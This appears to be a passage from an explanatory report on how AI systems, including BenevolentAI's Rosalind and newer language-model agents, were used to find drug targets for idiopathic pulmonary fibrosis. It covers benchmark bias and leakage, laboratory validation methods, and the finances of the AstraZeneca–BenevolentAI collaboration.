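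The bias also appears in Rosalind's arthritis experiment. Paliwal and colleagues stopped at the 600th gene because a run of more than ten genes just after it had no published evidence for a role in the disease. They took this as a sign of poor predictions, but genes that nobody has studied would also lack published evidence. The experts also considered a gene safer if earlier drug projects targeting it had reached clinical development. Both practices are sensible ways to avoid wasting laboratory time, but they also make an unfamiliar gene less likely to be tested.

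Well-studied diseases have a similar advantage. The 23.9% recall for discoveries after 2005 came from diseases with at least 30 recorded gene links. Across all diseases, and over a five-year window, the best recall was 14.7%. Rosalind did best on discoveries in the near future, so the shorter window should have made the task easier. The lower figure probably reflects how little was known about many of the diseases. IPF is much rarer than arthritis, so Rosalind's results for arthritis may overstate how well it works for IPF.

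Patel and colleagues built a correction into Retrieve to Explain that subtracts from each gene's score an amount that depends on how often the gene appears in the training sentences. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the correction's strength, and the team chose 0.5. At that setting, if one gene appears 100 times as often as another, the correction cuts the more common gene's odds tenfold relative to the rarer one's.

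One test matched genes with expert descriptions of what they do, giving rare and common genes equal weight. With the correction, the correct gene appeared in the first ten 43% of the time, up from 35%. In the trial test, the correction raised the AUROC only from 0.629 to 0.632. Companies seldom run trials on obscure genes, so that test has few of the genes the correction is meant to help. Stronger correction isn't always better, because some genes are famous for mattering in many diseases.

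This bias matters because BenevolentAI called the third IPF target "novel". Without a correction, genes that lung researchers already knew well would tend to rank high. The company has not disclosed what correction, if any, it used for IPF in 2022.

### Answers that leak into the test

A model can score well on a test because its training data contain the answers, a problem called leakage. Closely related diseases are one source of leakage. Paliwal and colleagues noticed that a model could learn the genes for one subtype of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and then get credit for predicting the same genes for another subtype. Excluding diseases with fewer than 30 linked genes removed many such subtypes, but it also limited the main test to diseases that scientists already understood fairly well.

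Dates are a harder problem. When Rosalind's team checked 50 of the dates it had assigned to edges, 74% were right and the rest were off by no more than a year. Patel and colleagues also had to keep the results of later trials out of their language model. The standard model for biomedical text had been trained on papers from after 2005, so they trained a smaller one from scratch.

Today's large language models were trained on most of the public literature, so testing them on older laboratory screens may measure only how much they have memorized. *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark in which such models rank genes by their effects in laboratory screens, therefore includes a separate set of 19 screens published after September 2025.

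In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much leakage can distort a ranking of drug targets. They asked six openly available language models which proteins would enter a first clinical trial for a given disease in a given year, from 2021 to 2026. For each protein that did, the list of candidates included ten others that companies had already tested in related diseases. The models answered first from memory, then with a knowledge graph restored to its state before the year in question, and finally with the newest version of the graph.

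Working from memory, the models had AUROC scores of 0.72 to 0.77. Counting the related diseases for which companies had already tested each protein gave a score of 0.754. Adding the older graph made little difference. With the newest graph, the scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.94, and five of the six models clearly beat the count. But for most of the correct answers, the newest graph included a record of the trial that the model was supposed to predict.

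Models that appear to forecast well may therefore be using evidence that already reveals the outcome. Dating the evidence as well as the outcomes fixes this. The success of the simple count also suggests that a model can predict drug companies' decisions quite well without identifying which targets would help patients, because companies tend to try proteins they have already tried elsewhere. Stronger models might do better than those Siu and colleagues tested, which had up to 70 billion parameters and had to answer yes or no without reasoning first.

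### Association and cause

A gene can have a strong statistical link with IPF just because the scarring changed its activity, and a drug against it may then do nothing for the disease. Researchers can mistake such an effect for a cause whether they use a graph, a set of sentences or a patient database, because all of these contain far more associations than proven causes.

Rosalind was meant to rank genes by their therapeutic relationship with a disease. Its scores did not differ significantly between targets that had succeeded in clinical trials and targets that had failed, probably because the recorded therapeutic relationships included targets supported only by early research, many of which would later fail. Rosalind could separate the two groups only after the team also trained it on trial results. The difference was still small, with a median score for trial success of 0.05 for the successes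 and 0.02 for the failures.

This is probably the most important negative result in the paper. A high rank from Rosalind meant that a gene resembled those scientists had connected with treating the disease. That is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it did not show that a drug against the gene would work.

Genetics offers a partial remedy, because people inherit their variants before they fall ill. Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues (2026), in *DrugTargetWorld*, give the example of PCSK9, a protein that affects cholesterol. Variants that reduce its activity indicated that blocking it would protect the heart, and drug trials later confirmed this. They also cite a finding that drug programmes with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to get from early human trials to the market as those without it.

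Such evidence also indicates whether a drug should block the protein or boost it. Rosalind's ranking can't show this, because its edges between genes and diseases don't include the direction of the effect. For many genes, no common variant has an effect large enough to measure, so scientists have to alter the gene in cells or animals to find out.

### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, researchers had largely moved on from models like Rosalind to agents, which are language models that can search databases, write and run code, and decide what to do next. *DeepEvidence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works with several biomedical knowledge graphs. One part searches widely for relevant genes and drugs, another follows promising connections from one source to the next, and a coordinating model records the evidence in a separate, small graph.

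DeepEvidence correctly answered 68% of a set of questions about identifying targets. Biomni and ToolUniverse, two general biomedical agents, scored 56% and 40%, and general language models scored 42%. All three agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, so the differences between them came from how they searched. The agents had to name a target that existing evidence supported, and they could look that evidence up. The result therefore measures how well they find and combine known facts more than how well they predict unknown ones.

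In October 2025 Insilico Medicine, which is developing the IPF drug rentosertib, announced a more specialised approach called TargetPro. This is a set of machine-learning models trained on targets that had reached clinical trials in 38 diseases, including fibrotic ones (Insilico Medicine, 2025). According to company figures published by BioSpace (2025), it retrieved 71.6% of known clinical targets, two to three times as many as general language models such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.

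The large gap is not surprising, because only TargetPro was trained on the kind of answer that the test rewarded. Siu and colleagues also point out that the company's benchmark does not account for when each target entered trials. A good score could come from recognising targets that everybody in the industry already knew.

Margolis and colleagues avoided both leakage and the uncertainty about causes by using simulated patients. They generated 20 populations of 54,000 people, with genes, blood proteins, health records and outcomes for each person. They chose in advance which proteins, from none to six, caused a heart disease, and added others that only appeared to cause it. The proteins had anonymous labels, so published knowledge could not help. An agent had to work out from the data how to measure the disease, which proteins caused it and whether to raise or lower each one, with a limited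 budget for simulated experiments.

Nine agents took part in 540 runs. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored highest, averaging 40 points out of 100, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 35. Both found 64% of the true causes on average, which is impressive for software working alone on raw data about unnamed proteins. But no agent could reliably tell the true causes from the misleading proteins. Opus 5 came first mainly because it was better at building a measure of the disease from scans and records.

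Each population also included a protein that improved the heart's appearance on scans but shortened patients' lives, a trap that would be familiar to a drug company. Agents lost up to 30 points for recommending that protein. In IPF, a target could similarly improve a laboratory measure of scarring without helping patients breathe or live longer.

The simulation covers only heart disease. Real agents could read the literature, which should help them with familiar proteins but would help least with a target that nobody has studied in the disease.

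## Choosing candidates and testing them in the laboratory

Scientists narrow a ranked list of genes and then test the remaining ones in cells, lung tissue and animals. AstraZeneca and BenevolentAI did not disclose how their joint teams did this for the third IPF target. But Standigm, a South Korean company that was not part of the collaboration, has published its own search for IPF targets from start to finish, and AstraZeneca has published some of its genetic and laboratory work on the disease.

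### Criteria that conflict

*Standigm ASK™* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes five criteria for scoring a gene: its biological relevance, the evidence that it causes the disease, how feasible it is to make a drug against it (tractability), toxicity and novelty. AstraZeneca looks for the right target, tissue, safety and patients, and also the right commercial potential, according to Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Target discovery at AstraZeneca*.

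Biological relevance usually means a plausible mechanism by which altering the protein would reduce scarring. A good biologist can propose one for most well-studied genes, so it is a weak filter by itself, whereas evidence from patients' DNA is harder to dismiss.

The gene also has to be active in the right cells. In *Machine Learning and Single-Cell Analysis Identify Molecular Features of IPF-Associated Fibroblast Subtypes*, Hou, Yang and Han (2023) measured gene activity in individual fibroblasts, the cells that maintain the lung's supporting fibres. They found ten subtypes, two of which were more common in IPF lungs and had unusually active genes for building scar tissue. A gene active only in those two subtypes is an attractive target because a drug against it might not affect healthy tissue. But the gene may be active only because the cell is already making scar tissue.

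Novelty conflicts with nearly every other criterion for choosing a target. Each new paper that connects a gene with IPF makes the gene a safer choice but a less novel one. AstraZeneca's functional genomics group, which looks for targets by altering genes in cells, told SelectScience that finding novel targets was its main challenge. Companies want novel targets partly for commercial reasons, such as a head start on competitors, and partly because the known IPF targets have produced few drugs. But a gene isn't more likely to lead to an effective treatment just because nobody has studied it. A common compromise is to choose a gene that scientists know well from another disease, or one whose protein interacts with familiar IPF proteins. In December 2025 Open Targets announced a metric for novelty, which could make companies' claims of novelty easier to compare if the companies adopted it.

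How a team combines the criteria also matters. Standigm turns its five scores into one, so high novelty can make up for weak evidence of cause. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of potential therapeutic targets for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, applied their filters one after another. They started with 734 proteins measured in blood and 154 in spinal fluid. They tested whether each protein's level affects the risk of IPF, using inherited variants that raise or lower that level, and 49 proteins passed. Only 12 of these also had altered gene activity in scarred lungs, and further checks reduced the list to four. Filtering in sequence is stricter, but it can lose good targets. A protein that helps start the disease and then returns to normal would fail the gene-activity filter.

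### AstraZeneca's search in patients' DNA

AstraZeneca published a genetic study of IPF in March 2021, with Maria Belvisi among the authors. *Identification of a missense variant in SPDL1 associated with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Dhindsa, Mattsson and colleagues, 2021) compared the DNA of 752 patients with that of 119,055 controls from UK Biobank, a British health study.

The team first tested 564,159 variants individually. The strongest signal came from a well-known region near MUC5B, a gene for a protein in mucus. The next strongest was a rare variant in SPDL1, found in 2.2% of patients' copies of the gene and 0.78% of controls' copies, an odds ratio of 2.87. The association fell short of the usual statistical threshold for such a broad search. But the variant was also more common among 1,028 Finnish patients than among Finnish controls, and the combined evidence was very strong.

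Dhindsa and colleagues then pooled the rare damaging variants within each gene, a method that can link a gene to disease even if every patient has a different variant. They found no new genes this way, even after adding 262 patients from an earlier study. But an analysis with mantis-ml, a machine-learning program that ranks genes, suggested that larger groups of patients would reveal more IPF genes.

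The genes that did stand out have strong genetic evidence but would probably be hard to target with drugs. TERT, RTEL1 and PARN help maintain telomeres, the caps that protect the ends of chromosomes. Variants that cut their proteins short raised the odds of IPF 14- to 43-fold. In these patients the harm probably comes from too little of the protein, so a drug would have to restore it, which is usually much harder than blocking it.

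SPDL1 was new to fibrosis research, but its protein helps cells separate their chromosomes when they divide, so blocking it might harm any tissue that renews itself. The study did not establish how the variant changes the protein, so it is unclear whether a drug should block or boost it. Only about 4% of the patients would carry the variant, but this matters less because a drug acting on the protein might also help patients without it.

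The study shows that AstraZeneca had the data and methods to look for the "novel rare variants" that Mene Pangalos mentioned in October 2022. He did not name any variants, so his remark does not link SPDL1 to a selected target. AstraZeneca runs a public website where outsiders can look up rare variants in 281,104 UK Biobank participants, as *Contribution of dominant and recessive model effects to the genetic architecture* (2026) did for pulmonary fibrosis. If the companies name the third target, anyone could look it up there.

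### How the lung scars

The lung's air sacs are lined with a thin layer of epithelial cells. In the usual account of IPF, repeated small injuries damage this lining in people who are vulnerable, often because of inherited variants, and the repair process does not stop.

TGF-β, a signalling protein involved in wound healing, drives much of this process. One form, TGF-β1, attaches to a receptor on a cell's surface, which activates a second receptor. The second receptor activates SMAD proteins inside the cell, and the cell then makes more matrix, the mesh of fibres that surrounds it (Han and Kim, 2025, *3D alveolar organoid drug screening model for targeting TGF-β1 in pulmonary fibrosis*).

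TGF-β turns fibroblasts into myofibroblasts, which contain contractile fibres made of the protein alpha-smooth muscle actin (α-SMA) and produce large amounts of collagen. Most myofibroblasts disappear once an ordinary wound has healed, but in IPF they persist and the lung stiffens. Blocking TGF-β could limit scarring, but the body also uses it to restrain inflammation and suppress some tumours, so companies would prefer a target that affects scarring and little else.

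Researchers disagree about where the myofibroblasts come from. Some think many start as lining cells and change through epithelial–mesenchymal transition (EMT), in which the cells lose their tight connections and begin to move. Han and colleagues built Standigm's search around this idea. *Genome-wide CRISPR/Cas9 screening identifies key profibrotic regulators of TGF-β1-induced epithelial-mesenchymal transformation* (2025) also treats EMT as closely tied to IPF. Hou and colleagues concluded that most of the scar-forming fibroblasts probably come from fibroblasts already in the lung. If that is right, a gene could control EMT in a dish and still have little effect on the scar.

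### Altering a gene in human lung cells

A common first test is to suppress or disable the gene in lung fibroblasts and see whether TGF-β can still turn the cells into myofibroblasts. Small interfering RNA (siRNA) destroys the RNA copies from which a cell makes the protein, so protein levels fall for several days. CRISPR cuts the gene itself, usually disabling it permanently.

*The inhibition of human lung fibroblast proliferation and differentiation by Gs-coupled receptors* describes a typical version of the test, applied to compounds. The researchers put 1,000 fibroblasts in each well of a plate, withheld serum for a day, and then exposed the cells to TGF-β and a compound for 48 hours. They then marked the α-SMA with a fluorescent antibody and the nuclei with a dye. To test a gene, researchers would silence or delete it before adding the TGF-β.

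Deleting a gene with a known role shows whether such a test works. SMAD3 carries the TGF-β signal inside the cell, so deleting it should prevent myofibroblasts from forming. *Highly efficient gene inactivation by adenoviral CRISPR/Cas9 in human primary cells* reports that deleting SMAD3 inhibited myofibroblast formation and, in cells from the airway lining, epithelial–mesenchymal transition (EMT).

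α-SMA shows what kind of cell the fibroblast has become, but not how much scar tissue it has made. *A high content, phenotypic ‘scar-in-a-jar’ assay* also measures fibronectin and two types of collagen, after giving fibroblasts from diseased lungs TGF-β for 72 hours.

These markers can fall even when the target is not useful. A poisoned cell makes less of everything, including α-SMA, so researchers have to check that the cells remain healthy. An siRNA can also silence other genes with similar sequences. Repeating the test with a different siRNA helps rule this out.

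Other hits are real but unhelpful. If cells need a gene to respond to TGF-β at all, deleting it will always reduce scarring in the dish, but a drug against it might be as risky as blocking TGF-β. Because the dose of TGF-β is artificial, even a clean result shows only that the gene matters for the response to that dose, not that it drives the disease in a patient. The test can also miss good targets, because a gene that acts through lining cells or immune cells may have no effect in a dish of fibroblasts.

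Results also vary with the person who donated the cells. Bäck, Bjärkby and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing throughput and robustness of the fibroblast to myofibroblast transition assay*, describe AstraZeneca's semi-automated version of the assay, which uses fibroblasts from healthy people and IPF patients. They found the variation between donors acceptable. The paper appeared more than two years after AstraZeneca selected its third IPF target, so the company may have used an earlier version for that target.

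### Lung slices and mice

A slice of lung contains many types of cell in their natural positions, so it can reveal effects that depend on several of those types. In *Defining the mechanism of galectin-3–mediated TGF-β1 activation*, researchers cut lungs removed during transplants into slices 0.4 mm thick. They rested the slices for two days and then treated them with drugs for four days.

The slices came from only three patients, all men in their sixties. With so few donors, one unusual lung can create an apparent effect or hide a real one. Transplant tissue is also taken late in the disease, when it may be too late to see the effect of a target that matters early. Because a slice has no circulation, immune cells cannot reach it from elsewhere in the body.

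Researchers can also use slices from people without IPF, but they have to induce scarring first. *Persistence of alveolar fibroblast-derived ADAMTS4+ cells in a preclinical model* (2026) reports doing this with five days of TGF-β, followed by three days of siRNA against the gene ADAMTS4. The siRNA reduced the rise in collagen. Starting the siRNA after the TGF-β is useful because patients also begin treatment with scarring already under way.

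The standard animal test uses bleomycin, a cancer drug that can damage the lungs. Researchers put it into a mouse's windpipe, and scarring develops within a few weeks. In a living animal, they can see whether altering a gene reduces scarring in a lung with a working immune system, and whether it causes obvious harm elsewhere.

*Histone methyltransferase KMT2A promotes pulmonary fibrogenesis via targeting pro‐fibrotic factor PU.1* (2025) reports an experiment in which a virus was used to silence the gene Kmt2a in mice, mainly in fibroblasts. After bleomycin, these mice had less collagen and less scarring under the microscope. Their α-SMA also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount, so a laboratory that measured only α-SMA might have dropped the gene.

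Timing causes many of this test's false positives. Bleomycin first injures and inflames the lung, which then scars. A treatment that reduces the early inflammation will therefore reduce the later scarring, even if it could not help a person whose lungs have been scarring for years. The scars also tend to heal on their own in young mice, but not in IPF. *Development of a miniaturized 96-Transwell air–liquid interface human small airway epithelial model* describes bleomycin animals as having limited value because species differ in lung anatomy, immunity and scarring.

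Some studies call a result validation even though nobody altered the gene. Chen and colleagues gave six mice bleomycin and six saline, and after 21 days checked whether the levels of their four candidates had changed. One candidate was fibronectin, which is part of the scar. Its level would rise in almost any scarred lung, so the rise is not evidence that blocking fibronectin would help.

### Standigm's search from ranking to result

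A study by another company, Standigm, is the closest published parallel to the work behind the AstraZeneca targets, though it used different software. Its graph had 73,227 entities and 4.4 million relationships from 36 sources. Like Rosalind, the program starts from embeddings. A neural network then weighs the paths through the graph between a disease and a gene to produce a score. One such path leads from IPF to the gene SNAI2 and on to a gene whose protein interacts with SNAI2's. Scientists can see these paths, which help explain why a gene ranks where it does.

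Han and colleagues trained the program to rank genes known to cause a disease above those merely associated with it, and associated genes above all others. They then tested it on hidden IPF links and measured its average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The program scored 0.148 when all associated genes counted as correct and 0.378 when only causal genes did. None of the other models scored above 0.1.

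| Step | Genes left |
|---|---|
| Keep the top 10% of the ranking | roughly 2,000 |
| Keep genes whose proteins interact with four EMT proteins | 28 |
| Keep genes at least twice as active in scarred mouse lungs | 4 |
| Remove AXIN, which can both promote and inhibit a related pathway | 3 |

The figure of 2,000 assumes that the program ranked all human protein-coding genes. If so, the ranking removed nine genes in ten, and the scientists then removed about 99% of the rest by choosing to concentrate on EMT. The mouse step was also weaker than it looks, because the team pooled RNA from three experiments at each time point, which hides how much their results varied.

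The three remaining genes were AMFR, MDFIC and NR5A2. TGF-β increased the activity of all three in cells. When the team silenced each gene with siRNA, the EMT markers moved back towards normal, the cells largely kept their original shape, and fewer of them migrated into a scratch across the dish. Cell growth did not change, so poisoning is unlikely to explain these results. The paper shows the sizes of the effects only in charts. In the text, Han and colleagues call the reduction in migration dramatic and describe the effects as similar across the three genes.

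All three genes tested were hits, compared with five of 55 in Rosalind's arthritis experiment. But Standigm's test was much easier to pass, because the scientists had chosen genes connected with SNAI2, CTNNB1 and TWIST1, and later measured the proteins of those three genes among their markers. Neither team tested a comparison group of genes chosen without its software.

The choice of cells is a bigger weakness. Standigm used no fibroblasts and no cells from patients. One test used a kidney cell line, and most of the others used L132, which the paper describes as normal lung lining. Cell banks list L132 as a contaminated line that consists of HeLa cells, from a cervical cancer. The team saw similar changes in markers in BEAS-2B, a line from the airway lining, so the result doesn't depend entirely on L132. The dose of TGF-β is also unclear, because the paper gives it as 5 ng/ml in one place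 and as 5 nM, about 25 times as much, in others.

The three genes also show how novelty can conflict with evidence. Han and colleagues call them all novel, but a 2021 paper they cite had already linked AMFR with lung fibrosis, connecting it to the change from fibroblast to myofibroblast. AMFR is therefore the least novel of the three and probably the best supported. MDFIC is more novel, but there is a safety concern. Byrne and colleagues (2022), whom they also cite, found that people who inherit two faulty copies of the gene can develop a disorder of the lymphatic vessels, so a drug that strongly blocked the protein might cause something similar.

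### AstraZeneca's cell screens

AstraZeneca had stronger laboratory methods than Standigm's study used. Labroots' *Arrayed Functional Genomics Screens for Identification and Validation of Drug Targets*, the abstract of a talk from October 2021, describes a system that can target every gene in the genome with CRISPR. In an arrayed screen, each well contains cells with a different gene disabled, and automated microscopes record the effects. To look for new IPF targets, AstraZeneca had adapted the system to fibroblasts taken directly from human lungs.

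AstraZeneca could therefore search for IPF targets without BenevolentAI's ranking. It could also have checked whether highly ranked genes were hits more often than other genes in the same cells, a comparison missing from Standigm's study. Neither AstraZeneca nor BenevolentAI has published such a comparison.

One named IPF target from the collaboration is SRF, a protein that controls the activity of other genes. In May 2023, BenevolentAI reported that AstraZeneca had tested SRF using CRISPR screening in human lung fibroblasts, then confirmed the result by silencing SRF with siRNA or blocking its pathway with a drug. Agreement between the three methods is much stronger evidence than a result from one, because each has different unintended effects.

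Biologists had long known that SRF helps to switch on the gene for α-SMA, so if the screen relied on that marker, SRF would have been a hit almost by definition. SRF also controls genes in muscle, including the heart, so any drug that blocked it throughout the body would raise serious safety concerns. These findings don't show that SRF is the third IPF target, because AstraZeneca had selected three by then.

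## Entry into AstraZeneca's portfolio and the payment it triggered

In October 2022, AstraZeneca selected the third IPF target and moved it from the joint search into its own drug discovery project. AstraZeneca could now decide what kind of drug to look for, how much to spend and when to stop. The selection triggered a milestone payment to BenevolentAI, which remained entitled to further payments if the project advanced.

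### What AstraZeneca committed itself to

Sharon Barr, AstraZeneca's head of biopharmaceuticals research, calls the choice of new targets "one of the hardest things we do" (Wingrove, 2026, *AstraZeneca strikes $40 million AI drug discovery deal with insitro*). Part of the difficulty is that the company has to choose before it has a drug, when it can examine only the target in much detail. Whether a drug will reach the scarred parts of the lung and whether patients will tolerate it depend largely on the compound, which nobody has made yet.

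In 2022, BenevolentAI launched a tool for assessing in advance whether a drug could act on a target without also hitting similar proteins, and whether competitors or existing patents would be obstacles. The company did not disclose whether anyone used the tool on the IPF target.

The companies also did not publish what AstraZeneca had to do after selecting a target. Such contracts often require the buyer to make reasonable efforts, but they rarely require it to finish a project that no longer looks promising.

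After a target is selected, chemists still have to find molecules that act on it and improve the best ones before they have a drug candidate. With its own ulcerative colitis drug, BEN-8744, BenevolentAI took two years to get from the start of the programme to a candidate, which it chose in September 2021. The company presented this as fast. The first human trial began in August 2023. At the same overall pace, a project that began in October 2022 would have reached its first trial around September 2026.

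Choosing a candidate does not guarantee a trial. BenevolentAI chose BEN-28010, a compound for brain cancer, as a candidate in July 2022. Two years later, BenevolentAI (2024) reported that it had finished the required safety studies and was looking for a partner to develop the compound further.

### The two agreements

The third IPF target came from the 2019 agreement. Under that agreement, according to In Vivo, AstraZeneca agreed to make an upfront payment, development milestone payments and tiered royalties, which are percentages of a drug's sales that usually rise as sales grow. The January 2022 agreement on heart failure and lupus included the same kinds of payment, plus research funding. In Vivo gives no sums for either agreement.

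BenevolentAI later disclosed one of them, a $15 million (£11.8 million) upfront fee that it received in January 2022. The fee covered the heart failure and lupus work, not the IPF target.

In September 2024, BenevolentAI said it could still earn discovery, development and commercial milestone payments from the collaboration, as well as royalties. Commercial milestone payments are usually due when a drug goes on sale or its sales reach an agreed level. The company did not publish the royalty rates, the size of the milestone payments or the events that would trigger them.

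### How large the October payment could have been

BenevolentAI first recorded upfront fees as deferred revenue, meaning payment for work it still had to do, and moved them into revenue as the work progressed. In 2022 it measured progress by estimating how many working days its staff needed to complete each part of the contract. By contrast, it normally recorded milestone payments as revenue when it achieved the agreed result, such as AstraZeneca's selection of a target.

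The milestones for the heart failure and lupus targets can't have averaged more than about £0.7 million each. BenevolentAI's revenue in the first half of 2024, which included both milestones, was £2.8 million. Over the same six months, its deferred revenue fell from £11.6 million to £10.2 million. So about £1.4 million of the revenue had already been recorded as deferred revenue, which leaves about £1.4 million for everything new, including the two milestones.

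A similar calculation for 2022 covers the third IPF target directly. At the end of that year, BenevolentAI reported £2.9 million of deferred revenue from the £11.8 million fee. If this was the part it had not yet earned, the other £8.9 million was included in the year's revenue of £10.6 million. That would leave about £1.7 million for the year's three milestones and any other revenue from the original agreement, so the milestones would average less than £0.6 million each. This estimate is less certain because the accounting note is brief and could also mean that £2.9 million was the part already earned, which would raise the limit on the average to about £2.6 million.

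| Payment | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront fee, 2019 agreement | Not disclosed | – |
| Upfront fee, 2022 agreement | $15 million | Disclosed |
| Everything from AstraZeneca, 2019 to mid-2024 | About £32 million | Disclosed |
| Three milestones of 2022 together | At most about £1.7 million | Estimated, less certain |
| Two milestones of 2024 together | At most about £1.4 million | Estimated |
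| Later milestones and royalty rates | Not disclosed | – |

The payment for the third IPF target was therefore probably in the hundreds of thousands of pounds. If all seven milestones were about this size, they accounted for at most about £5 million of the £32 million. AstraZeneca paid mostly for BenevolentAI's work and the use of its platform.

The fee is small next to the cost of a drug discovery project, so paying it does not show that AstraZeneca had great confidence in the target. Its willingness to assign its own scientists and laboratories to the project is better evidence, but the companies have not disclosed how many people worked on it or for how long.

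### An early payment compared with later ones

Later milestones are usually much larger, but most projects never reach them. Companies compare such payments by multiplying each one by its chance of falling due and then discounting it for the wait:

value today = payment × probability ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

BenevolentAI valued drug programmes in its 2021 accounts using probabilities of success and a discount rate of 12% a year. The table uses the same rate, but all its payments, probabilities and dates are invented and are not estimates of AstraZeneca's terms.

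| Event | Payment | Chance | Years away | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca selects the target | £0.5m | 100% | 0 | £0.50m |
| It chooses a drug candidate | £2m | 40% | 3 | £0.57m |
| It starts the first human trial | £5m | 30% | 4 | £0.95m |
| It starts a final-stage trial | £15m | 8% | 8 | £0.48m |
| Regulators approve the drug | £60m | 4% | 12 | £0.62m |

The £60 million approval payment multiplied by 4% is £2.4 million. Dividing this by 1.12 to the power of 12 (about 3.9) gives a present value of £0.62 million. The four later payments have a total face value of £82 million but are worth £2.6 million today. The selection payment makes up less than 1% of the maximum total payment and 16% of the total present value.

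Royalties would add to this. If the drug's annual sales were £400 million for ten years after approval and BenevolentAI received 5%, the company would collect £200 million in total. At the same odds and discount rate, that income would be worth about £1.2 million today.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. BenevolentAI's directors also checked their own valuation at a discount rate of over 23%. At 23%, the later milestones in the example are worth £1.5 million instead of £2.6 million. A company that is short of cash has even more reason to prefer early payments, because it may fail before it can collect the rest.

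### Terms in other agreements

AstraZeneca and BenevolentAI never published a maximum value for their agreements, although many companies do. When BenevolentAI signed with the German drug maker Merck KGaA in September 2023, it announced payments of up to $594 million, of which only a "low double-digit million dollar" sum was due on signing (BenevolentAI, 2023). The work was also different, since Merck wanted BenevolentAI to find and develop compounds, initially for three targets.

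Exscientia, another company that used AI to design drugs, published the terms of a single project with the French drug maker Sanofi. It received $4 million upfront in early 2024 and could earn up to $41 million before human trials and over $300 million later. Exscientia had identified the project itself and already had compounds with promising early results. The upfront payment was several times the likely fee for AstraZeneca's third IPF target, which is reasonable because Exscientia was supplying compounds as well as an idea.

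In October 2026 AstraZeneca signed an agreement with insitro, a Californian company that combines machine learning with experiments on lab-grown cells. The agreement covers MASH, a severe liver disease, and cardiomyopathies, which are diseases of the heart muscle. Wingrove reports that AstraZeneca will pay $40 million upfront and up to about $1.46 billion in milestone payments, plus a single-digit percentage of sales.

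| | BenevolentAI, 2019 and 2022 | insitro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Kidney disease and IPF, then heart failure and lupus | MASH and cardiomyopathies |
| AI company's main task | Help to find targets | Study causes of disease and take targets as far as a drug candidate |
| Upfront payment | $15 million in 2022; 2019 sum not disclosed | $40 million |
| Maximum milestones | Not disclosed | About $1.46 billion |
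| Royalties | Tiered, rates not disclosed | Single-digit percentage |

insitro's upfront payment is more than two and a half times BenevolentAI's in 2022, but this doesn't mean that AstraZeneca now pays more for a target. AstraZeneca will nominate the targets that insitro takes forward, and insitro will do much of the work that AstraZeneca took on itself after selecting the IPF target. AstraZeneca will then run and pay for any clinical trials. Because insitro's work continues up to the choice of a candidate, the new agreement gives the AI company a larger part in what happens after target selection.

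Barr also told Reuters that a target is "no longer novel" by the time AstraZeneca reads about it in a major journal. That is a reason to be cautious about software that relies heavily on published papers, although it can still combine old findings in ways nobody else has noticed.

### Who gains from an announcement

BenevolentAI spent £71.9 million on research and development in 2022, so a payment of £0.6 million would have covered about three days of that spending. The company had more to gain from showing investors that a large drug maker had again chosen one of its targets.

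On 6 December 2021 BenevolentAI agreed to merge with Odyssey, a listed company set up to find a private business and take it public. The deal valued BenevolentAI at €1.1 billion before new investment. Nine days later, BenevolentAI announced the selection of the first IPF target, and Odyssey published the news "in the context of the Combination". Both companies had a strong reason to publicise the selection, but the timing does not show that anyone arranged it to help the deal.

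AstraZeneca had also invested in BenevolentAI. Odyssey named it among the investors in a €135 million share sale that accompanied the merger, and BenevolentAI later called AstraZeneca's investment "significant" without giving the amount. Because AstraZeneca was both a customer and an investor by October 2022, its choice of targets is a slightly less independent endorsement. The effect was probably small, since starting a poor drug project to support BenevolentAI's share price would be expensive.

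The milestone payments for portfolio entry gave BenevolentAI an incentive to propose targets that AstraZeneca would accept. These are not always the targets most likely to help patients, because a project committee may be more willing to approve a familiar kind of protein with a convincing story. The later milestones and royalties counter this incentive only weakly because they are distant and uncertain. A stronger safeguard is that AstraZeneca has to pay for the work on any bad target it accepts.

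News about these projects is also likely to be one-sided. BenevolentAI announced all seven selections, but AstraZeneca can end an early project without telling the public. Large drug companies generally list only drugs that have reached human trials, so a target abandoned before then never appears on the list. The number of projects still active could be seven or far fewer.

BenevolentAI has written off another investment because of a decision by the company that owned the drug. BenevolentAI had a 10% economic interest in that drug. In 2021 the owner finished a first trial but dropped its plan to run the next one itself. BenevolentAI had no control over the decision and reduced the recorded value of its interest from £10.7 million to zero. The public learned of this because the interest was already in BenevolentAI's accounts at a stated value. A milestone that depends on a future event normally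 does not appear there, so losing one would not produce a write-down.

### What became of BenevolentAI

BenevolentAI began to shrink within months of the October selection. After its eczema drug failed in a trial in 2023, it planned to lay off up to 180 people, about half its staff, and reduce its laboratory space. In April 2024 it cut 30% of its remaining employees, closed its US office and gave up plans to sell software products, according to Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI pivots back to 'TechBio' roots, causing more layoffs*.

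Income from AstraZeneca was also falling as the search for targets ended. BenevolentAI's revenue dropped from £10.6 million in 2022 to £7.3 million in 2023, despite some new income from Merck. Its cash and short-term deposits fell from £130.2 million at the end of 2022 to £38.1 million in June 2024, and its market value fell from about £365 million at the end of 2022 to £81 million in September 2024.

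In December 2024 BenevolentAI announced another restructuring, with more job losses. It had wanted to take some of its own drugs into late-stage trials, but now planned to find partners for them earlier and concentrate on products for other drug companies. Fierce Biotech reported that it expected its cash to last into 2027.

This mainly affected who might collect the later payments. It did not necessarily harm the IPF project, which AstraZeneca was running and could continue even if BenevolentAI went out of business.

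In February 2025, BenevolentAI's board proposed leaving the Amsterdam stock exchange to save money. The company planned to merge into Osaka Holdings, an empty private company in Luxembourg that would take over all its assets and liabilities (BenevolentAI, 2025). Shareholders would receive one Osaka share for each BenevolentAI share. More than 95% of the votes supported the plan, according to BenevolentAI's *Result of Extraordinary General Meeting and Delisting from Euronext Amsterdam* (2025). The merger took effect on 12 March 2025, and the shares left the exchange the next day. The original company ceased to exist, and Osaka Holdings took the BenevolentAI name.

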